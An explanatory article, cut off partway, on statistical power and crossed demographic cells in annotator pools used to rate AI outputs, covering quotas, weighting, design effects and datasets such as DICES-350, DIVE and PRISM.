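# Crossed demographic groups and statistical power in annotator pools matched to a population

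## What a matched annotator pool is, and what crossing categories adds

Annotators are people who rate or compare the outputs of AI systems, or other texts and images. Developers use these judgments to train systems and to measure how well they behave. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people worked on the human feedback platforms of the developer Anthropic between May 2025 and April 2026, producing around 133 million exchanges. The work is listed as choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour in a passage from Anthropic's technical report on the model Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' policy clauses.

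Much of this work feeds a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest version into four steps. First, annotators rank several possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several people ranked the same output, the developer merges their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer builds a reward model, a program that scores any output based on those rankings. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model names Jacob Zuma, another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check, and the annotator prefers the second answer. The developer then trains the reward model to score the second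 answer above the first.

Some judgments differ between demographic groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of 104 annotators in the United States, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. It was called unsafe by 36% of the 25 White annotators and 70% of the 23 Black annotators. The result of a majority vote could therefore depend on whom the researchers recruited.

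Whether that is a problem depends on what the developer wants from annotators, and Coyne separates three roles. In the first, annotators extend the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers took this view with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how well their answers matched the researchers' own. A demographically lopsided pool is not a problem in that role. In the second, annotators supply evidence. If the evidence is about what a community thinks, the pool should resemble the community. If it is about harm itself, the pool needs a wide range of people, because the people a harm affects may be the only ones who notice it. In the third, annotators have some authority over how the system behaves, as a "mini-legislature" that stands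 for the public, and their claim to that authority rests mostly on being representative.

How much groups differ is also an empirical question, and the answer varies with the task. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 annotators chose the preferable action in a series of everyday scenarios, and their preferences were consistent across the recorded demographic groups. Most of those annotators lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the result has little bearing on wider differences between countries. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues found small differences when people rated how harmful AI-generated images were to them personally. A woman gave a higher score than a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no tendency either way.

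### Margins and cells

A matched pool is a group of annotators recruited so that its mix of chosen demographic attributes, such as age group or nationality, follows a target population or a fixed design. A fixed design might require equal numbers from every ethnic group. Such a pool is diverse, in Coyne's terms, but not representative of a country in which the groups differ in size.

A margin is a pool's distribution on one attribute, ignoring the others. A cell is one combination of values on several attributes, such as women aged 50 and over. A pool can match the population on every margin without matching it on every cell, as an invented pool of 100 people shows.

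| Cell | Share of population | People in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 30% | 50 |
| Women 50 and over | 20% | 0 |
| Men under 50 | 30% | 10 |
| Men 50 and over | 20% | 40 |

Half of the population and half of the 100 annotators are women, and 60% of each group is under 50. The pool matches both margins, meaning the overall shares by gender and by age, yet it contains no older women. The number of older women could be anything from 0 to 40 without changing either margin, because the recruiter can replace a younger woman with an older one and an older man with a younger one. Weighting, the usual correction for an unbalanced sample, counts answers from underrepresented people more heavily, so it cannot help when a group has no annotators in the pool.

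Published checks often cover only the margins, meaning the totals for each attribute separately. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset of annotators' preferences from several countries, with samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. It compares the samples with their targets in a separate table for each attribute. Such tables can show that a country's sample has enough women and enough members of each ethnic group, but not how many women are in each ethnic group.

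A recruiter can close this loophole with a crossed quota, which sets a target for each cell as well as each margin. But each added characteristic multiplies the number of cells. Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups make 30 cells, and Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of AI risk across cultures, the 12 annotators from India formed three language groups, each half women, which leaves two people per cell.

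### Averages, gaps and interactions

Once the cells contain annotators, researchers can estimate three quantities, which reports often fail to distinguish. The first is the average rating in a cell. The second is a gap, the difference between the average ratings of two groups or cells. The third is an interaction, the part of a cell's average that the sum of its attributes' separate effects does not account for.

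Suppose that annotators rate the harmfulness of a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5, and that the true averages are as follows. (These numbers too are invented.)

| No interaction | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Men | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Older women rate the replies 0.8 points more harmful than younger men do (3.4 versus 2.6), and the separate gender and age differences account for the whole gap. Being a woman adds 0.4 points at either age, and being older adds 0.4 points for either gender. The older women's rating could therefore be predicted from the ratings of the other three groups.

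| Interaction | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Men | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The same sum still predicts 3.4 for older women, but their true average is now 3.8, so the interaction is 0.4. It is also the difference between the age gap among women, 0.8, and the age gap among men, 0.4. Assigning the whole 0.4 to older women is partly a convention, because it takes younger men as the baseline. If analysts instead measure each attribute's effect from the overall average, the same interaction appears as a deviation of 0.1 in every group, upward for older women and younger men and downward for younger women and older men.

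Whether two attributes interact also depends on the scale used to combine their effects, so a claim of interaction is incomplete unless it states the scale. Suppose 10% of younger men, 20% of younger women, 20% of older men and 40% of older women call a reply unsafe. On an additive scale, being older and being a woman each add 10 percentage points, which predicts 30% for older women. The actual share is 10 points higher, so there is an interaction. On a multiplicative scale, each attribute doubles the share, which predicts 40% for older women, so there is no interaction.

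Interactions appear in real ratings. In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) modelled 101,286 safety judgments of chatbot conversations. They estimated that White and South Asian women reported more safety risks than men of the same group, while East Asian women reported fewer than East Asian men. Averaging the gender gap over the whole pool would obscure these opposite patterns. Some of the evidence is limited, since only 24 annotators were in the East Asian category. Models with interactions also predicted the ratings about as well as models without them. Gender may affect ratings differently in one group even if most judgments can be explained by single attributes, or by the individual annotator and the conversation.

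### Crenshaw's argument and its statistical reading

The interest in crossed groups comes more from law and Black feminist thought than from statistics. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality for the way race, sex and other social positions jointly shape what happens to people. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) criticised American courts for a "single-axis" view, under which a plaintiff could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not discrimination based on the combination of the two.

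Her first case, like the invented pool, had people in the margin for women but none in the cell for Black women. Five Black women sued General Motors over a seniority system under which they had lost their jobs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so none of them had enough seniority to survive a layoff. But it had hired white women, and the court concluded that there was no sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. It would not let the plaintiffs combine that claim with one about race.

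In another case, against Hughes Helicopters, the judges refused to let a Black woman named Moore represent all women or all Black employees. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, who held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs over the years in dispute. Crenshaw pointed out that under such a rule, a firm may employ too few Black women for any disparity to reach statistical significance. The same problem can arise with any small group that needs its own analysis.

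Her claim about discrimination is broader than a statistical interaction. Black women, she wrote, sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes share the experience of Black men, often face the two combined, and sometimes face something that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Only the last of these resembles the second table of ratings, while the combined effects fit the first table well enough. Quantitative researchers have tended to focus on the last kind. In their 2023 paper, Homan and colleagues describe intersectionality as several demographic predictors interacting to produce effects that no single predictor explains.

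Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, warn against equating intersectionality with statistical interaction. They use "intersectionality" to mean a framework for thinking about the experiences of people in a given social position and the systems of power that produce them. An interaction term in a regression measures whether those experiences have a non-additive effect on one particular outcome. They may not, so failing to find a significant interaction neither proves nor disproves that the experiences exist.

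Health researchers disagree about how often effects add up. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* rejects the additive assumption and cites an experiment on referrals for a heart procedure, in which the mock patients differed in age, gender and race. *Understanding unequal ageing* finds that differences in health between crossed groups are typically large and mostly additive. Both can be right, because effects can fail to add up for one outcome and still add up for many others. For annotator pools, this means that the average of a crossed group can be worth estimating whether or not an interaction exists. In the first table of ratings, older women and younger men differ by 0.8 points even though there is no interaction.

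### Standard error, significance and power

The averages in those tables were true values, which nobody observes. Researchers have only the annotators who happened to join, and another draw of annotators from the same cell would have given a somewhat different average. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from draw to draw. For a simple average, it equals the standard deviation of the individual values (their typical spread) divided by the square root of the number of people. If each annotator contributes one average rating, and these have a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 annotators give a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 points, and halving it to 0.1 takes 100 annotators.

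A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. With 25 annotators and an observed average of 3.4, it runs from about 3.0 to 3.8. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true average. Some papers, including both by Homan and colleagues, instead use Bayesian models, whose 95% intervals have a more direct meaning. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside the interval.

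By convention, analysts call a gap statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. In the lynching conversation, the gap between 36% of 25 people and 70% of 23 has a standard error of about 13.5 percentage points and a p-value of about 0.01. The gap is therefore significant, though its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7 to 61 points. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration from a set of 1,340.

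With a large sample, a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter for most purposes. Using nearly 32,000 responses, Rastogi and colleagues report a difference between their youngest and oldest annotators with a p-value below 0.01, but the probability that one of the youngest gives a higher harm score than one of the oldest is only 0.503.

Studies with small cells often miss true differences. Power is the probability that a study finds a true difference of a given size statistically significant. Suppose two cells have 25 annotators each and the true gap between their averages is 0.4 points. The standard error of the gap, which combines the errors of both averages, is about 0.28, so the observed gap must exceed about 0.55 to be significant. The power is therefore about 29%. With 100 annotators in each cell, it rises to about 81%, close to the 80% that researchers commonly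 aim for.

An interaction is harder to detect than a gap of the same size because it combines the errors of four averages. With 25 people in each of four cells, the 0.4-point interaction in the second table would reach significance about 17% of the time. Such a pool will therefore usually give a non-significant result whether or not the interaction exists.

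## Choosing the categories and filling the cells within a budget

Researchers largely determine the size of their cells before rating begins, when they choose which attributes to cross, how finely to divide each one, and how to allocate a limited number of annotators among the combinations.

### An invented study with 90 cells

Suppose a developer wants to know how harmful a chatbot's replies seem to people in five countries. It crosses three age groups (18 to 29, 30 to 49, and 50 and over), two genders, five nationalities (American, Brazilian, German, Indian and Nigerian) and three political positions (progressive, centrist and conservative). That makes 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 90 cells. The developer hires 1,200 annotators, each of whom rates 50 replies from 1 to 5, for 60,000 ratings. Each annotator receives $22.50, the amount Rastogi and colleagues paid for sessions that lasted 37 minutes on average,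 so the total pay is $27,000.

With 1,200 people in 90 cells, the average cell holds 13.3, but few cells would be close to that size in a pool that mirrored the population. Suppose one nationality makes up 20% of the combined population, half of its members are women, 20% of those women are 50 or over, and 10% of the older women are conservative. Older conservative women of that nationality then make up 0.2% of the population, and a pool of 1,200 would include 2.4 of them on average. If annotators join at random, the chance of getting none is about 9% (0.998^1,200), and the chance of getting at most one is about 31%.

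Comparing ways of recruiting requires sizes for the other cells too. The invented population has 20 small cells that each hold 0.2% of people, 40 medium cells with 0.9% each and 30 large cells with 2% each. The small cells together hold 4% of the population, but because there are 20 of them, a random pool of 1,200 has about an 85% chance of leaving at least one empty.

### Sharing out the places

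The cheapest approach is to set quotas on the margins only. The invented study would need 13 targets (three ages, two genders, five nationalities and three political positions), and the recruiter would close each category once it was full. This works well for estimating the average of a large group, such as all women or all Germans. But it does not control how many people fall in each cell, which is how the invented pool of 100 ended up with no older women.

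A crossed quota prevents that by setting 90 targets. If the targets are proportional to the population, a simple average over all annotators estimates the population average. But the target for a small cell is still 2.4 people, which the recruiter has to round to two or three, so crossing guarantees little more than that the cell isn't empty. As a compromise, the recruiter could cross age and gender within each nationality, which takes 30 targets, and set separate political targets for each nationality, which takes another 15.

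Equal allocation gives every cell the same number of people, here 13 or 14. It suits a study that mainly compares cells, because the standard error of a gap between two cells depends heavily on the size of the smaller one. If annotators' average ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between a small and a large cell has a standard error of 0.68 points under proportional quotas and 0.39 under equal allocation. However, the pool no longer resembles the population, because 22% of the annotators come from cells that hold 4% of the people.

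Oversampling is a compromise in which the recruiter fills each small cell to a useful minimum and divides the remaining places among the other cells in proportion to the population. With 12 people in each of the 20 small cells, 960 places remain, enough for nine people in each medium cell and 20 in each large one.

After oversampling or equal allocation, analysts need weights to estimate the population average. An annotator's weight is the share of the population in their cell divided by the share of the pool in that cell, so people from an oversampled cell count for less. In the oversampled version of the invented study, annotators in small cells have a weight of 0.2 and everyone else has 1.2.

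Weights correct the proportions but lower the precision. In a simulation described in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course on survey methods, a representative set of labels for a text would include six from each of two types of annotator, A and B. One of the simulated sets has six from type A but only three from type B, and the correction uses each type B label twice. This gives 12 labels, but they still come from nine people. If individuals vary equally in both types, the number of equally weighted annotators that would give the same precision is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is (6 × 1 + 3 × 2)² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 144/18 = 8, one fewer than the number of people who supplied the labels.

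In the invented study with oversampling, the weights sum to 1,200 and their squares sum to 1,392, so the same formula gives an effective size of about 1,030.

| Allocation of 1,200 places | People per small cell | People per medium cell | People per large cell | Effective size for the population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas on margins only | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled | Near 1,200 if the cells happen to fall in proportion |
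| Proportional crossed quota | 2 or 3 | 10 or 11 | 24 | 1,200 |
| Oversampling of small cells | 12 | 9 | 20 | About 1,030 |
| Equal allocation | 13 or 14 | 13 or 14 | 13 or 14 | About 870 |

Oversampling seems worthwhile here. It makes the small cells five times as large, while the standard error of the population average rises only from 0.029 to 0.031 points. That loss of precision is acceptable because the average covers 1,200 people, while the small cells would otherwise have only two or three each. However, the medium cells shrink from about 11 people to nine. Equal allocation reduces overall precision more than oversampling does and gives each small cell only one or two more people. It helps the medium cells most, so it makes sense mainly when every cell matters equally.

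These weights also require the population share of every cell, and no census counts people by age, gender, nationality and politics at once. When analysts know only the margins, meaning the population shares for each attribute separately, they can use raking, one of the corrections Eckman and colleagues list. Raking adjusts the weights until the pool matches the population on gender, then on age, then on each remaining attribute. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the analyst repeats the cycle until all the margins agree. A cell can still get too much or too little weight, because raking doesn't use the cells' population shares.

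### Costs beyond the pay

All four allocations cost $27,000 in pay, but they differ in how hard the annotators are to find. If a platform has already recorded its members' attributes, the recruiter can invite only those who qualify. Rastogi and colleagues did this for age, gender and ethnicity on Prolific, an online platform that supplies research participants.

Otherwise the recruiter has to screen people, questioning about 6,000 to find 12 in a cell with 0.2% of the population. If the questions take one minute and are paid at the same rate as the ratings, screening costs about $3,650, or 14% on top of the study's pay. The same 6,000 people would also include 12 people, on average, for every other small cell. By chance, nearly half of those cells would still be at least one person short, so the recruiter would need to screen more people.

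That calculation holds only if the platform's members resemble the population, and they usually don't. Eckman and colleagues note that crowdworkers tend to be younger, more educated, and lower-income than the population. If older conservative women are a quarter as common on the platform as in the country, the cost of screening for their cell quadruples.

Sometimes no budget can fill a cell, because the platform has too few people of the required kind. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) wanted at least 100 annotators in each of 21 countries for *D3CODE*, a dataset of judgments about offensive language, but fell short in South Korea and Qatar. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set up separate recruitment for 33 countries outside the United States and the United Kingdom for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. A country qualified if it had more than one eligible worker on Prolific. A country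 that barely qualified would have too few workers to fill 18 cells of age, gender and politics.

Quality checks then remove some of the people who have been paid. Rastogi and colleagues recruited between 690 and 750 annotators and kept 637 for their main analyses, a loss of 8% to 15%. The invented study treats all 1,200 annotators as usable. A real study that lost 15% would have to recruit about 1,410 people to keep 1,200, which would raise the total pay to nearly $32,000.

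The losses may also fall unevenly across cells. Homan and colleagues screened for annotators who disagreed unusually often with everyone else, kept giving the same answer, or worked at an odd speed. They inspected each suspicious case by hand before removing anyone. The manual check matters because a group with a distinctive view of safety will disagree with the majority. Checking annotators on items with an obvious answer is safer. Rastogi and colleagues mixed in harmless pictures, such as a photograph of a dog, and expected annotators to mark them as not at all harmful. With either check, the recruiter should reserve some money to refill the cells that lose people.

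### Choosing and coarsening the attributes

Using fewer cells puts more people in each one at no extra cost. The invented study could merge progressives and centrists, which would give 60 cells of 20 people. It could instead replace the five nationalities with two regions, for 36 cells of about 33, or drop politics, for 30 cells of 40.

Which of these is acceptable depends on what the developer intends to claim. A developer who will report only how harmful each nationality finds the replies has little reason to fill separate cells for conservative women, though a political quota within each nationality may still keep the pool from leaning toward one side. If the annotators are supposed to act as Coyne's "mini-legislature", leaving out political balance is hard to justify.

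A pilot study can also help identify which attributes matter. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) suggest collecting ratings from a broad pool first and then recruiting for those attributes. Their measure compares how much members of a group agree with one another and how much they agree with outsiders. They then score each attribute by its most distinctive group. However, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and an attribute with many small groups has more chances to produce an extreme one. In a small pilot, such an attribute may therefore seem important because of noise.

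Some attributes are impractical or unsafe to use. Recruiters must know the attribute before inviting someone to fill a quota, and a proportional quota also requires population figures. Davani and colleagues limited their gender quotas to men and women because collecting information about non-binary gender could endanger annotators in many countries. People could still choose another answer, but only 41 of the 4,309 did. Rastogi and colleagues also used two genders, because they could not recruit equal numbers from other gender groups on Prolific.

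Coarse categories also have a drawback, since the people within them may differ. Rastogi and colleagues filled their "EastAsian" cells from two of Prolific's categories, East Asian and Middle Eastern, and their "SouthAsian" cells include Southeast Asians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that East Asian annotators give an average harm rating of 3.0 and Middle Eastern annotators 3.6. The cell's average would be 3.12 if 80% of its annotators were East Asian and 3.30 if the split were even. Two studies using the same label could therefore find different results just because their cells contained different mixes of annotators.

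Age groups raise the same difficulty. The oldest group begins at 44 for Rastogi and colleagues and at 50 for Davani and colleagues, so a 46-year-old is in the oldest group of one dataset and the middle group of the other. Even when their quotas are coarse, researchers can record exact ages and detailed backgrounds so that others can regroup the annotators to match another study.

Researchers should settle the categories before recruitment, while merging cells can still change who is invited. Deciding this early also prevents them from choosing a merger because it produces a striking result, which can happen when they merge cells after seeing the ratings.

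### Why political labels do not travel

Political labels vary in meaning across the five countries of the invented study, while gender and age mean roughly the same thing in each. In the United States, a "liberal" is usually on the left, whereas Germany's best-known liberal party, the Free Democrats, favours free markets and low taxes. People who call themselves conservative in India and Brazil may want to preserve quite different things.

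A single scale from progressive to conservative also combines several disagreements, so it has no obvious place for a traditional person who values self-expression. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey that separated whether people preferred traditional or secular answers from a chatbot from whether they put security or self-expression first. All four combinations were common in each of the five countries studied.

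Inconsistent labels can create an interaction by themselves. In an invented example, religious people in each of two countries rate a joke about religion 0.6 points more harmful than non-religious people do. In the first country, 80% of conservatives and 20% of progressives are religious, so conservatives' average rating is 0.36 points higher. In the second, the shares are 50% and 40%, and the gap is only 0.06 points. An analyst who crosses nationality with politics will find an interaction of 0.30 points, even though religion has the same effect in both countries. The cell averages do differ in this way, but only because "conservative" covers a different mix of people in each country. It would be a mistake to conclude that the two nations react differently to religious jokes.

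For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. They aimed for a balance of gender, political spectrum, age, ethnicity and country, and classified people in both countries on the same range from liberal to conservative. Their regression had separate terms for politics and country but no interaction between them, so it estimated a single gap between liberals and conservatives for both countries and could not show whether the gap differed between the two.

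The invented study asks annotators where they stand politically by the standards of their own country. It sets the political quotas separately for each nationality, and its analysts compare progressives with conservatives within each country before averaging across countries. "Conservative" therefore means conservative relative to the annotator's own country, and the pool's conservatives are five different groups, one for each nationality.

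Another option is to measure values directly. Davani and colleagues had their annotators complete a questionnaire that psychologists had tested across cultures. Its 36 statements cover six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and authority. Scores on such a questionnaire are easier to compare between countries than party labels. But Davani and colleagues collected the scores after the ratings, too late to use them for recruitment, and screening annotators with all 36 statements would be expensive.

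### What "representative" samples match

Suppliers sell ready-made samples under names such as "representative", but these samples can differ widely in how closely they match the population. When Kirk and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, Prolific matched its samples to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender. It offered them only for the United Kingdom and the United States, with a minimum of 300 people. Kirk and colleagues found that the samples still deviated somewhat from recent census figures, and they could only partly correct this.

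The polling company YouGov recruited the 15,000 people in the survey of chatbot preferences. It matched its samples to each country on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race, but not on politics. Ali and colleagues show that researchers can recruit for political balance on Prolific, but they had to set that target themselves.

Buyers should also ask whether a supplier uses crossed quotas, because a sample "matched on age, ethnicity and gender" may match the population only on each trait separately.

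### What published pools contain

The datasets most used for this kind of question vary widely in how their cells were filled. DICES-350, the third phase of the data that Homan and colleagues analysed, contains 350 chatbot conversations. DIVE is Rastogi and colleagues' collection of image ratings, and Community Alignment contains preferences between chatbot answers.

| Pool | Annotators | Attributes used for balancing | Resulting group sizes | Described by |
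|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 104 kept of 123, United States | Age crossed with race, 12 cells | 2 to 18 per cell | Prabhakaran and colleagues |
| D3CODE | 4,309 in 21 countries | Limits on gender and age within each of eight regions | 53 to 135 people aged 50 or over per region | Davani and colleagues |
| DIVE | 637 kept, United States and United Kingdom | Age, gender and ethnicity, all crossed, 30 cells | 23 to 25 recruited per cell, about 21 kept on average | Rastogi and colleagues |
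| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Age, ethnicity and gender in two countries; gender elsewhere where possible | Minimum of 300 for each of the two matched national samples | Kirk and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries, of whom 2,215 are in balanced subsets | Age, gender and ethnicity | About 440 per country on average in the balanced subsets | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |

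The plan for DICES-350 was to have roughly equal numbers of annotators in 12 combinations of three age groups and four racial groups, which would have put about ten of its 123 people in each. After 19 unreliable annotators were removed, there were two White millennials and 18 White people from Generation X or older. The removals can't fully explain this imbalance, because the group of 18 must have been well above its target before them. Prabhakaran and colleagues judged some of the combinations of age and race too small for a reasonable significance test. Adding gender, a further attribute, would split the 91 people in the 12 cells into 24 cells of about four.

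D3CODE is about 40 times larger, but some of its groups are still small. Its rules capped men, women and people aged 18 to 30 at 60% each of a region's annotators, and required at least 15% to be 50 or over. The recruiters missed that minimum in Latin America, where 71 of 549 annotators were 50 or over, and in Sub-Saharan Africa, where 53 of 530 were. Women made up 41% of the Sub-Saharan annotators. If the same was true of the older ones, the region had about 22 older women, or roughly five to 11 per country, since two to four countries represented each region. All the annotators also reported a high level of English, which narrows the pool in ways that quotas on age and gender cannot correct.

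DIVE has the most evenly filled cells of the five, partly because its scope was limited. It did not cross nationality or politics, and it required annotators to have some education beyond secondary school, fluent English, a good record on Prolific and a willingness to see harmful content. Taking the same approach in the invented study, with 24 people in each of its 90 cells, would require 2,160 annotators and $48,600 in pay, which is 80% over budget.

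Kirk and colleagues had the opposite priorities for PRISM. They wanted a wide range of countries, and they paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, so 1,500 people cost roughly £15,750. PRISM's two national samples are meant to resemble their countries, which keeps minority cells small. In a sample of 300, an ethnic group with 6% of the population has 18 members. Splitting them by two genders and three age groups leaves three people per cell.

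Community Alignment used two separate pools of people. YouGov recruited 15,000 people to answer a survey, while the dataset comes from 3,603 others, hired through a data labelling platform for $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. The researchers avoid calling the balanced subsets of this second pool "representative" because they matched them on fewer attributes than the survey sample.

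### From the pool to the single item

A well-filled pool does not guarantee that each item gets a balanced set of ratings. Eckman and colleagues observe that large annotation projects typically collect about three labels per item, too few to be representative for any one item. In Community Alignment, 2,582 prompts have ten or more annotators, which is more than usual but still far below the number of cells in a crossed design. If the invented study spread its 60,000 ratings over 1,000 replies, each reply would receive 60 ratings, fewer than one per cell.

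Researchers have to decide how to distribute items among annotators as well as places among cells. In DICES-350, all 104 annotators rated all 350 conversations, so every item has the same mix of people. This design is affordable only when there are few items. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues shuffled the 1,000 images separately within each cell and divided them among its members, about 50 each, so every image has ratings from at least 20 of the 30 cells. Davani and colleagues ensured that at least three people from each region rated every text.

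A project that leaves the mix of annotators on each item to chance may have to collect its ratings again. In the first phase of the project that produced DICES-350, 96 annotators from India and the United States rated 990 conversations, but the mix of the two countries varied from one conversation to the next, so a difference between two conversations could reflect who had rated them. Homan and colleagues report that the project had the same conversations rated again by 96 people, 13 of them from the first group, with equal numbers from each country for every conversation. The second round added more than 33,000 judgments.

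## How precise the estimate for one cell is

In the invented study, an average cell of 13 annotators supplies 650 ratings. These are weaker evidence of how that group sees the chatbot's replies than 650 ratings from different people would be, because some people are severe and others lenient, so one person's ratings tend to be alike. If an unusually severe annotator joins a cell, all 50 of their ratings push its average up, and another 50 from the same person would push it the same way.

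Ratings grouped by annotator have the same structure as medical surveys that sample several patients from each doctor's practice, with annotators in place of practices and ratings in place of patients. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the two extremes for such surveys. If patients of one practice are no more alike than patients of different practices, the effective sample size is close to the number of patients. If all the patients in a practice are identical, measuring more than one adds no information, and the effective sample size is the number of practices.

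### Deriving the standard error

Suppose for now that the developer cares only about the replies in the study, and that analysts have subtracted each reply's average across the whole pool, so that a very harmful reply doesn't make its annotators look severe. What remains of each rating has three parts:

rating = cell average + annotator's severity + residual

An annotator's severity is how far their typical rating lies above or below the cell average. The between-annotator variance, A, is the variance of severity. The residual is the rest of a rating's difference from the cell average, including the annotator's particular reaction to one reply and any carelessness, and its variance is R.

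Now take the average of one annotator's k ratings. The severity is the same in all of them, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The residuals differ and partly cancel, which reduces their variance to R/k. The annotator's average therefore has a variance of A + R/k. Averaging over n independent annotators divides both terms by n:

variance of the cell average = A/n + R/(n × k)

Adding annotators shrinks both terms, while adding ratings per annotator shrinks only the second.

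In the invented study, A is 0.25 and R is 0.75. With 13 annotators and 50 ratings each, the variance is 0.25/13 + 0.75/650 = 0.0204, and the standard error is its square root, 0.143 points. An analyst who wrongly treated the 650 ratings as independent would divide the total variance of 1 by 650 and get a standard error of 0.039. (An annotator's average has a standard deviation of about 0.51 points with these values, roughly half the 1 point assumed in the earlier examples.)

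About 94% of the correct variance comes from the first term, so the number of ratings per person has little effect on the standard error. It would fall only to 0.139 if each of the 13 people rated an unlimited number of replies, and rise only to 0.147 if each rated 25 instead of 50.

### The design effect

The design effect is the correct variance divided by the variance that the same number of independent ratings would give. Dividing one formula by the other gives:

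design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho), the intra-cluster correlation, is the between-annotator share of the total variance, A/(A + R). In the invented study it is 0.25, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25. The 650 ratings give about as much information as 49 independent ones, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √13.25, or 3.6.

Even a modest correlation among one person's ratings can make the estimate much less precise when each person rates many items. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which uses the same formula for students taught in groups, puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20. With a correlation of 0.05 and 50 ratings per person, the design effect is 3.45, and a naive standard error would be little more than half the correct one.

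The allocations considered for the invented study lead to these standard errors:

| Annotators in cell | Where this size occurs | Correct standard error | If ratings are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Small cell, proportional quota | 0.364 | 0.100 |
| 9 | Medium cell, oversampling | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| 12 | Small cell, oversampling | 0.149 | 0.041 |
| 13 | Any cell, equal allocation | 0.143 | 0.039 |
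| 24 | Large cell, proportional quota | 0.105 | 0.029 |

The naive standard error for two people is smaller than the correct one for 24. All of these standard errors cover only sampling error, so they don't account for the possibility that older conservative women on a platform differ from those who never join one.

### False findings and how to avoid them

Suppose two cells, each with 13 people, have the same true average. An analyst who treats the ratings as independent will underestimate the standard error of the gap between the observed averages. The analyst will call the gap significant when it exceeds 1.96 of these underestimated standard errors, which equals only 0.54 correct standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap that large about 59% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

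In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) found a similar problem in evaluations of summarisation programs. They used real annotators' ratings to simulate studies of equally good programs, with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three annotators judged everything, standard tests falsely found a significant difference in about 40% of the simulations. With 60 annotators sharing the work, the error rate was still about three percentage points too high.

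In those studies the same people judged every program, so a severe annotator marked them all down. The errors arose because annotators also differed in which program they preferred. A comparison between demographic groups is more prone to error because each annotator belongs to only one of the groups, so a severe annotator lowers only that group's average.

Steen and Markert suggest two remedies. The first is to average the ratings into independent units before testing. For a cell, that means averaging each annotator's ratings and treating the 13 averages as 13 observations. The correct standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √13, provided that everyone rated about the same number of replies. The second is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each annotator their own baseline, called a random intercept, and estimates how much these baselines vary.

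Even with either remedy, 13 people is a small sample. The standard deviation is also an estimate, and with 13 people the true value could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.7 times the observed one. To allow for this, the 95% interval should extend 2.18 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. With two people the multiplier is 12.7, which would typically give an interval of about 4.6 points either way on a scale only 4 points long. Analysts can avoid this by assuming that individuals vary equally in every cell and estimating the variance from all 1,200 annotators. The interval for two people is then about 0.7 points either way, but its accuracy depends on that assumption.

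### The POPQUORN ratings

The POPQUORN dataset shows how much conclusions can depend on how the analysis treats annotators. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced the dataset, which contains judgments on four language tasks. In one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw 50 comments, which produced 13,036 ratings, or 8.7 per comment. Prolific supplied the sample, which was matched to the United States population on sex, age and race.

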